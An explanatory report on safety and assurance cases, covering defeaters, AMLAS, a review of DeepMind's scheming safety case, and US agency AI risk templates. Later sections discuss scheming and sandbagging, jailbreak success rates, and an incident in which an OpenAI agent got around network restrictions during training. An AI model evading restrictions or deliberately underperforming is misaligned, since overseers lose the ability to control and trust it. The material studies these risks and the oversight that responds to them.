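The FDA kept its estimate, partly because the survey did not define a person-month. It also argued that most of the effort goes into identifying hazards and finding effective mitigations, which manufacturers had to do anyway. The extra work of writing a case may therefore be modest for a company that has already analysed its hazards, but an organisation that has never done so would have to do that analysis as well.

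### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper on regulation that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is safe. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the aircraft could kill somebody. An engineer doing that for the Nimrod would have had a reason to check whether the compartment really had fire suppression.

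Haddon-Cave had a similar concern about GSN. A typical diagram starts with the claim that the system is safe, and its author can easily arrange everything else to support that claim. He cited a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York, a leading developer of the notation, about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and support it only with a reference to the hazard log. For the Nimrod, such a diagram would have pointed to a log in which 40% of the hazards were open.

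Confirmation bias also affects people who are not writing a safety case. Boeing did not have to write one for the 737 MAX, and its engineers still relied on a favourable assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. Leveson's objection is strongest if the safety case format makes the bias worse, and establishing that would require a controlled comparison.

As one remedy, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled", and identifying where they are not, instead of arguing that "the system is safe". An author can then report an unresolved hazard without contradicting the main claim.

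Independent challenge also matters. The Military Aviation Authority considers a safety case regime healthy only if somebody has the skill to question its claims and assumptions. Independence alone is not enough, since QinetiQ was formally independent and approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it. Reviewers also need time. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may comment mainly on its presentation.

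### Recording doubts as defeaters

A more systematic reply to Leveson is to make the search for objections part of the case. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it, and authors and reviewers record each one along with how they dealt with it. There are two main types, which the invented morphine pump can illustrate:

- A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. If the claim is that every dose limit is correct, a record of a patient who received an overdose within the limit would rebut it.
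- An **undercutting defeater** weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. If nurses selected a drug from the library for 95% of infusions during a trial, somebody might object that they knew researchers were watching. The claim could still be true, but the trial would be weaker evidence for it.

The manufacturer could answer the second objection with pump records from wards where nobody was observing. If those records showed a rate of 80%, the manufacturer would have to revise the residual risk. Without the records, it would have to leave the doubt in the case so that whoever accepts the risk can consider it.

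Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their revised method for building assurance cases. It requires authors to justify each step of the argument, search for defeaters, and show that no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the decision. They also have to ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. If the pump's library contained ten drugs and one had the wrong limit, a test of one drug chosen at random would still pass 90% of the time, compared with 100% if every limit were right, so a pass is weak evidence. A test of all ten would expose the error. NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024) describes a US defence research project that combines the method with automated reasoning software.

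People record defeaters inconsistently. For *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for a good record and turned them into a standard card. The card covers who raised the doubt, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team responded. It also includes the residual risk, the events that should prompt another look, and any arguments the team rejected. In their example, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that it may meet unexpected turbulence higher up.

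Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and showed that the format could be used in different fields. They left user studies for future work, so it is unclear whether the cards help reviewers find more problems or make better decisions. A card for the Nimrod would have required the ministry's team to record why it considered H73 tolerable. Someone who read the card carefully might then have asked for proof of the fire suppression system.

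### The lack of evidence that cases work

NASA sponsored two reviews of assurance cases by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. The first (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and surveyed ways of evaluating them. The second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), gathered the benefits that supporters claim and the evidence for and against each one. Much of that evidence comes from practitioners' experience, which can help explain how a case might be useful but cannot establish how much difference it made.

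People have recommended assurance cases without waiting for better evidence that they make systems safer. A presentation by MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, places assurance cases at the strong end of a scale, above testing and analysis. The scale ranks types of reasoning and does not compare their safety records.

Some researchers have tried to express confidence in an assurance case as a number. Rushby (2017) notes that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such proposals. Graydon and Holloway found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their inventors usually supported them with worked examples instead of controlled experiments.

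A very simple method shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an author splits an argument into 50 independent claims and is 99% sure of each. Multiplying the figures gives:

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61%

If the author merges an assurance case's claims into ten broader ones and is still 99% sure of each, multiplying those probabilities raises the overall confidence to about 90%, even though the system and the evidence haven't changed. A list of specific unresolved doubts would be more useful to the official who has to accept the risk, because each doubt points to something to investigate.

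Defenders of assurance cases can fairly reply that other methods lack this kind of evidence too. Nobody has run a controlled trial comparing airliners with and without level A software development. But aviation has a long record of low accident rates with its current methods, which a new regime in another field would lack at the start.

### Using language models to write and review cases

Language models could make assurance cases less work to write and review, and researchers have begun to test both uses. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four models to review cases from health care, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help the case's author. All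 four are now well behind the best available models, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

A better model would still lack any information missing from the documents. Given only the Nimrod safety case, it could have listed every open hazard in seconds and perhaps noticed inconsistencies. But it could not have discovered that the compartment had no fire suppression without accurate design records or a report from someone who had looked inside.

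Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, gave an AI agent access to a company's technical files on a wildfire monitoring system. The system has to meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The agent searched the files and wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven of the law's requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a source document. The other 49 may point to gaps in the company's documentation, which would be useful to know before an audit.

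The 86% figure measures whether the agent cited a document, not whether the document was correct or supported the claim. The researchers trained a second model to check whether each piece of text supported the claim above it, and it was 88% accurate on records from an independent auditor. The largest version of that test had only 30 pairs of statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. One expert, the person in charge of the product, also rated the model's explanations for 60 decisions, giving them an average plausibility score of 3.06 out of 5.

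## What changes when the system uses machine learning

A trace runs from a hazard to its mitigations, to the evidence that they work, and to the residual risk. Machine learning can weaken each of these links, more in some systems than in others. A program that flags bleeding on brain scans has only one function, and engineers can list the ways it might fail. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, attempts almost any task a user describes. The fictional hospital that drafts its discharge summaries with AI uses this kind of model, and the hospital's figures are again invented.

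### Hazards without a fixed list

The hospital based its hazard log on one task, drafting summaries. Suppose the software also has a chat box beside each draft. A nurse asks it to translate a patient's instructions into Portuguese, and a junior doctor asks it for a child's dose of an antibiotic. A mistranslation or a wrong dose could injure a patient, but neither hazard is in the log because nobody bought the software for those tasks.

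Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system before it operates, because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only by testing it after training. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that researchers had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics, which an analyst who looked only for coding hazards would have missed.

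Hazards also depend on what the model is connected to. A model that can only draft text cannot change a prescription, but the same model could if the hospital let it edit patient records.

Older technologies also have unforeseen hazards, and Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with uncertainty and human behaviour. They argue that AI differs in timing, because people keep finding new behaviour in an AI system after the point at which an aircraft's design would have settled. The hospital's job is still easier than the model developer's, because it needs to list only the hazards that its own deployment makes possible.

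### Mitigations that cover many hazards at once

The lock on a thrust reverser guards against one failure, whereas safety training teaches a model to refuse many kinds of harmful requests, and an output filter checks every reply for many kinds of harm. A hazard log could link the same filter to 50 hazards, and all 50 links would look equally sound.

Suppose the hospital's supplier tests its filter on 1,000 replies that it ought to block:

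| Hazard | Replies tested | Replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 900 | 899 (99.9%) |
| Another patient's details | 80 | 78 (97.5%) |
| Dangerous dose | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| All | 1,000 | 990 (99%) |

The supplier could truthfully report that the filter blocks 99% of harmful replies, even though it blocked only 65% of those containing dangerous doses. The 65% comes from only 20 tests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The hospital therefore needs a separate result for each hazard that it links to the filter.

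Safety training is harder to examine because engineers cannot separate it from the model and test it alone, and further training to fix one problem may affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Lee and colleagues distinguish between limits that the surrounding system enforces and limits that depend on the model's behaviour. If the model has read-only access to patient records, an engineer can inspect the permissions and confirm that it cannot change a prescription. If it has full access but has learned to refuse such changes, the engineer can only test it on many requests, which may not resemble future ones. For a serious hazard, the hospital should choose read-only access.

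### Evidence that goes out of date

When the supplier replaces the model, the hospital has to measure the new model's omission rate. Until it does, the hazard log will still show a good test result for a model that the hospital no longer uses.

Lee and colleagues point out that organisations often rely on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. A medical device manufacturer can agree its update tests with the FDA in advance through a change control plan, but a hospital that rents a model may not know that the model has changed.

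Changes within the hospital can have the same effect. The model might drop more allergies if the hospital instructs it to keep summaries under one page, or extends the service to a ward where patients have longer and messier records. The log should therefore record the model version, instructions, tools, user group and date for each item of evidence. The hospital also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce updates, since staff cannot follow the links from a change they have not heard about.

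### Residual risk with clustered failures and unknown rates

Testing gives weaker evidence when a model's failures are correlated. Suppose the hospital tests 3,000 summaries and finds no omissions. If the trials are independent, the rule of three puts the omission rate below 0.1%. But if the summaries come from 60 record formats, with 50 from each, and the model either handles a format every time or fails on it every time, the hospital has run only 60 independent trials, and the model could still fail on up to 5% of formats. Each of those formats would affect every patient whose record used it, in every hospital with the same model. A second model that checks the first may have the same weak spots, which adds to the problem of dependence between mitigations.

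For many hazards, nobody knows how often the dangerous situation arises. Consider a public chatbot that handles ten million conversations a year, with a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests:

- If one conversation in 10,000 includes a dangerous request, the chatbot receives 1,000 of them and ten get through.
- If one in 100 does, it receives 100,000 and 1,000 get through.

The filter and its test result are the same in both cases, but the number of failures differs by a factor of 100. The hospital can count its patients with allergies, but a developer has no comparable count of the people who will try to misuse a model it has not yet released.

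Persistence matters as well. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, based on models that developers released up to July 2025. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 6.7%

A test that allowed only one attempt would have shown the safeguards working 93% of the time. Attacks had been succeeding less often, but Bengio and colleagues still found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. They attribute these gaps partly to how quickly developers build and release models.

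### Methods from driverless vehicles

Engineers who work on driverless vehicles have done much of the work on repairing the trace. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published one of the main methods in 2021. They named it AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which an invented campus shuttle with a camera-based pedestrian detector can illustrate:

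1. **Scoping.** Engineers take a hazard from the analysis of the whole vehicle, such as "the shuttle hits a person crossing the road", and define what the detector must do to help prevent it.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this role into measurable requirements. For example, the detector must find a pedestrian within 25 metres in at least nine of any ten consecutive images, including in rain and at dusk.
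3. **Data.** They work out which images they need to meet those requirements, then check that the collection is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A collection with no wheelchair users would be incomplete.
4. **Model learning.** They train the detector, record the reasons for their design choices, and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the finished detector on images that the developers have not seen.
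6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the detector, check that the rest of the shuttle can cope with its mistakes, and watch for conditions that differ from those they assumed.

The York team provides a GSN argument pattern for each stage. Once engineers have filled in all the patterns, they have a safety case for the detector that traces the original hazard through the requirements and data to the test results. EASA's proposals for machine learning in aircraft also trace requirements through data.

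AMLAS starts from the vehicle's hazard analysis, so it cannot compensate for a hazard that the analysis missed. Its guidance is also mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. The hospital could adapt the stages on scoping, requirements, verification and deployment to its language model. But the supplier controls the training data and training records, so the hospital's argument would probably have a gap where it should cover data and training.

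UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists topics and common mistakes for the developer to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark for safety. The developer also has to define *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is false. If the shuttle's safety case claims that the detector loses sight of a pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 encounters, the operator has to count how often this happens on the road. If the rate were three in 10,000, the developer would have to revise the claim or fix the detector, even if nobody had been hurt.

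ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers hazards that arise from faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when every part works but the design is not good enough, as when low sun blinds a camera. It adds guidance on data, safety requirements for AI, the assurance argument and monitoring after release.

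These methods give engineers a better record of what they did and why. As with safety cases in general, a better record does not establish that vehicles built this way have fewer accidents.

### Limiting use and watching for change

If nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose model, an organisation can restrict the model to uses whose hazards it can list. Lee and colleagues recommend claims that hold only under stated conditions. The hospital might claim its system is acceptably safe "for drafting summaries for adult inpatients, from the current record, for a clinician to review and sign". It could then remove the chat box so nobody can ask the system for a translation or a dose. A staff policy against such requests would be a much weaker mitigation because it depends on busy people remembering it.

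Restrictions can create new hazards. The nurse may have needed the translation, and may now paste the patient's instructions into a public chatbot. The hospital should add this hazard to the log and perhaps provide a proper translation service.

Monitoring can show when the conditions no longer hold. Suppose staff compare 600 AI drafts a month with the full records of patients who have allergies. At the original rate of 0.5%, they should find about three omissions. The hospital decides that eight or more will trigger a review of the hazard log:

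| True omission rate | Expected omissions in 600 drafts | Chance of a review that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | About 1% |
| 1% | 6 | About 26% |
| 2% | 12 | About 91% |

The hospital would usually notice within a month if the rate quadrupled, but could easily go several months without noticing that it had doubled. A lower trigger or a larger sample would help, but the first would cause more false alarms and the second would take more work. The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, so the hospital should investigate sooner if several come from the same ward or record format.

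Few published safety cases for AI link their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found such links in no more than 10%. Many studies also claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing whether the baseline was safe. Others cited tests without stating how recent, independent or repeatable they were.

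In response, Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates in which authors must state their comparisons and thresholds, the quality of their evidence, and the changes that would require a new assessment. They also offer patterns for common problems, such as justifying a model update, and apply the approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

The templates would expose many gaps, but an author can complete one and still make a weak argument. Suppose the hospital accepts each new model if its omission rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the previous version's. Five updates could each pass this test and together double the rate from 0.5% to 1%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. Thresholds can also be hard to interpret. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below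 a limit of 0.25. The person accepting that risk would still need to know what kind of harm the score represents and who might suffer it.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm in this way when used inside the company. The argument has two parts:

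- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks meant as proxies for the real abilities. This kind of reasoning, called an *inability argument*, avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has the right aims.

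*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument using Assurance 2.0. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then modelled the system, did their own search for routes to harm, checked the evidence and wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments against the original. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

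The reviewers compared the case with what they would expect in an established safety-critical industry:

| Standard element | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Hazards | Three threat models, covering sabotage of code, research and decisions, but no structured log of causes and severity |
| System description | Details of the models tested, but no clear boundary for the deployed system, its tools or its users |
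| Definition of severe harm | None in the case |
| Quantitative risk target | None |
| Criticality class, which sets how rigorous the work must be | None |
| Links from safety requirements to tests | None |
| Residual risk summary | None |
| Period of validity | Immediate successor models within four months, with no measurable criteria for ending it sooner |

A trace can start from the case's three threat models. But without a risk target or criticality class, nobody can determine how much evidence would be enough. The reviewers judged the criticality to be high, mainly because the possible harm was severe and the model might be used across Google. DeepMind had also listed some doubts about its own argument, but did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable.

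#### How strong the objections are

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. The tests covered the model itself, but a deployed system may also have tools, memory and stored information about its surroundings. DeepMind had also not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

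They also challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is less convincing because the loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

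Both examples show that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and do great damage before anyone stops it. They were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could escape detection. They are still relevant because DeepMind's main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, was broader than scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording deliberately because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm in any case.

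DeepMind has argued elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to state which harms its safety case covers. Their position is more practical, since a reviewer cannot check a claim about severe harm without knowing what the term includes.

It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on a deployment. The company cited it in the document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro, but has also described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was a research exercise, the missing elements are much less serious. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. They praised the company for setting out its argument and tests clearly enough for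 outsiders to criticise.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important gaps with about four person-months of work. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 in particular, because one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method, and because team members had noticed many of the problems on their first, unstructured reading.

### How AI developers use safety cases in late 2026

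AI developers have adopted the idea of a safety case faster than the engineering practices behind it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases for their most capable models. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing the tests and mitigations they planned to use, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for the most capable models "nascent".

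Some company policies contain parts of a trace. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commitment by Anthropic to identify the most relevant risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The research organisation METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That gives OpenAI a process for accepting risks, but the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is much harder to check than a numerical target.

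eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Requiring this documentation would move the assessment to well before release, when a model can already cause harm if it escapes its test environment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them.

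OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards that the company uses from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies on four kinds of mitigation:

- training the model to behave as intended;
- restricting its access to files, tools and networks;
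- blocking dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring its behaviour and responding to problems.

The balance between training a model to behave safely and restricting it from outside changes from stage to stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI does not yet think it can rely on training alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it may have access to the internet and the company's source code, and its own behaviour matters more.

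An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows how monitoring can lead to better mitigations. An AI agent in a training exercise got around its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A hazard log entry for the incident would link the hazard to the failed mitigation, its replacements and a testable response time.

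Outside scrutiny is also increasing. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. These assessors should have much better access than the DeepMind reviewers had. However, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's decision to dismiss them had left colleagues afraid to speak openly. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Their letter gives only their side, but a safety case depends on staff feeling free to report doubts about it.

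None of this yet gives a reliable figure for the remaining risk. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numerical scores for DeepMind's evidence, partly because the underlying probabilities would have been highly subjective. Experts could still offer a range, but one as wide as one in ten to one in a million would not help an official decide whether to accept the risk.

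This uncertainty is greatest for rare, severe harms from general-purpose models. The hospital can still count missing allergies, measure how many its clinicians catch, and estimate the harm from the rest, because it has restricted the model to one task, knows how many patients are exposed, and can check the results against their records.

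## What US agencies' AI risk templates ask for and how they were used

Since 2023, US federal agencies have had to assess AI risks in two settings. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure used a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess how AI could endanger sectors such as energy and water. Under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies must also assess the AI they use themselves, such as software that drafts notes on veterans' medical appointments. Neither the template nor the rules required a full trace for each hazard.

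### The audit of 17 sector assessments

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave nine sector risk management agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. Each agency leads risk management for one or more sectors, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does for water. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure.

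In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, audited all 17 assessments. GAO took six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment and checked the list with experts, including some at DHS. It then judged whether each assessment covered all, some, or none of each activity's elements.

| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it | The rest |
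|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identifying mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Linking mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment included the likelihood of the risks it identified, and none had a measure that combined likelihood with the size of the harm.

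GAO gives two examples of assessments that did not match specific mitigations to risks. One identified risks from using AI to manage communications networks and mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping the networks reliable, but did not name any. The other listed mitigations for attacks that use AI without linking them to the particular risks it had described.

Such links matter because a mitigation may work against one kind of attack but not another. One assessment's mitigations included a kill switch for AI that an attacker has compromised. A water company could use it to turn off its own AI, but not to stop a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to its staff. DHS's guidance covered both kinds of attack.

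GAO's test was easier to pass than ISO 14971's traceability requirement for medical devices. An assessment only had to document which risks its mitigations were meant to address. It did not have to show that the mitigations worked or estimate the residual risk. Each assessment also covered a whole sector, which may contain thousands of companies, so a missing link between mitigations and risks in the water assessment does not show that any particular water company had failed to match its safeguards to its hazards.

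#### Why the links were missing

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, and most said they lacked data on how their sectors used AI. GAO also blamed the template, which most of the agencies had followed. The template had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the mitigations, but did not cover likelihood, the level of risk, or the links between mitigations and risks. These omissions match the three activities that no assessment fully covered, which suggests that the agencies mostly supplied what the template required.

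Some gaps may have causes other than the template, because likelihood is hard to estimate for a new technology. GAO also suggests that agencies did not link mitigations to risks partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. An agency cannot judge whether its mitigations are sufficient without knowing the level of risk, but it can still record which risk each mitigation addresses.

In August 2024, DHS issued a revised template that covered links from mitigations to particular uses of AI, and percentages or rankings for the risks. GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. Linking a mitigation to a use is less precise than linking it to a hazard, because one use can have several hazards. For example, AI that controls a water treatment plant might add too much chlorine, add too little, or stop responding.

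DHS agreed to close the remaining gaps and planned to issue new guidance by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. DHS said a further order in March led it to pause the wider infrastructure policy during a federal review. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted the first assessments.

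### What OMB requires for high-impact AI

OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets rules for agencies' own use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one on 3 April 2025. It does not cover national security systems, and its risk management rules do not apply to intelligence agencies.

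The main safeguards apply only to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use qualify, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who can receive benefits and screening job applicants.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test it and prepare a plan for mitigating the risks;
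- complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, potential impacts, planned mitigations and costs, and a schedule for reassessing it;
- have somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment;
- obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk, who must also receive the reviewer's comments.

The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight, and collect feedback. People affected by its decisions must have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI.

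These requirements include most of the parts of a trace, but do not connect them:

| Part of a trace | Closest requirement in M-25-21 | What an agency can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the impacts of using or not using AI | Specific hazards and their causes |
| Mitigation | A mitigation plan, and "planned mitigation measures for anticipated negative impacts" | Which hazard each measure addresses |
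| Evidence | Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards | Proof that each mitigation works |
| Residual risk | None | Any estimate, for one hazard or for the whole system |
| Risk acceptance | A signature | A statement of how much risk the person is accepting |

OMB lists seven general sources of risk, such as inaccurate outputs, discrimination, and using AI for a task that does not suit it. These can prompt an assessor to look for hazards, but "inaccurate outputs" is too vague to analyse. OMB also encourages agencies to keep testing the risk management measures for AI they buy. This comes closer to checking that mitigations work, but it is a recommendation, not a requirement.

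#### A compliant assessment without a trace

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to flag disability claims that may be fraudulent. Its impact assessment lists three potential impacts: wrongly suspended payments, more errors for people with records from several states, and leaks of medical data. It also lists three mitigations: a caseworker reviews each flag, staff learn to interpret the program's output, and claimants can appeal. The agency tests the program, a colleague reviews the assessment, and an official signs it.

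The agency could do all this and comply with the wording of M-25-21, even though none of the three mitigations prevents a leak of medical data. The reviewer might notice, since OMB expects reviewers to identify gaps, but would have to match the two lists without help from the form.

The official also has no figure for the remaining risk. Suppose the program flags 1,500 valid claims a year, caseworkers clear 1,000 of them, and 100 of the other 500 claimants win their payments back on appeal. Then 400 people a year wrongly lose their benefits, and another 100 go without them until their appeals succeed. An official who saw these figures might refuse to sign, or might require a second caseworker to review each suspension.

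M-25-21 does not prevent an agency from making this calculation, and encourages agencies to develop their own practices. It also directs them to let trained, accountable officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". Such an official may know the program well but also be under pressure to launch it. M-25-21 has no equivalent of the user representative in *MIL-STD-882E*, so nobody who speaks for disability claimants has to agree to the 400 wrongful losses.

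### Agency forms and the public inventory

OMB lets each agency decide how to record its impact assessments, though it requires a council of agencies' chief AI officers to develop shared templates.

According to the Department of Labor's compliance plan (2025), the chief AI officer's team designed an Impact Assessment Form and analyses each proposed use of AI with the office that wants it. The team then discusses its findings with specialists in areas such as civil rights, privacy, disability, purchasing and law. If the team and the office cannot agree, the department does not authorise the use. For high-impact AI, both must sign the assessment and the risk rating.

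The department also plans to hire an outside auditor when the chief AI officer's team has helped build a system, so that the team does not check its own work. If an audit finds that a use of AI does not comply, the office has three months to correct the problem before the department orders the use to stop. OMB's memorandum includes no such grace period.

This process brings in people who could spot hazards that a programmer would miss. The form records the minimum practices that apply and how the office will follow them. However, the plan does not require staff to link each mitigation to a hazard or to estimate the remaining risk.

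Agencies also have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and the fields for this are the same across government. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes nine fields on risk management for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple-choice questions about whether the agency has:

- tested the system before deployment;
- completed an impact assessment;
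- obtained an independent review;
- set up monitoring;
- trained the staff who operate it;
- provided a fail-safe;
- established an appeal process.

In another field, the agency selects the steps it took to gather feedback. The only free-text field covers the potential impacts and how the agency identified them. There is no field for the hazard that a mitigation addresses or for the residual risk.

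The benefits agency could describe its three impacts in the free-text field and truthfully answer "yes" to all seven questions. The public would have no way to learn that the agency had done nothing about leaks, because OMB does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) adds that inventory descriptions are typically a single sentence, without the context needed to understand the system.

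### How a use can fall outside the rules

An agency does not have to follow the minimum practices if it decides that a use is not high-impact, runs it as a pilot, or waives a requirement.

The decision on impact matters most because it determines whether the agency needs an impact assessment at all. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) reports that they classified 445 of these, or about 12%, as high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories presumed to be. That is about one for every four uses they did classify as high-impact.

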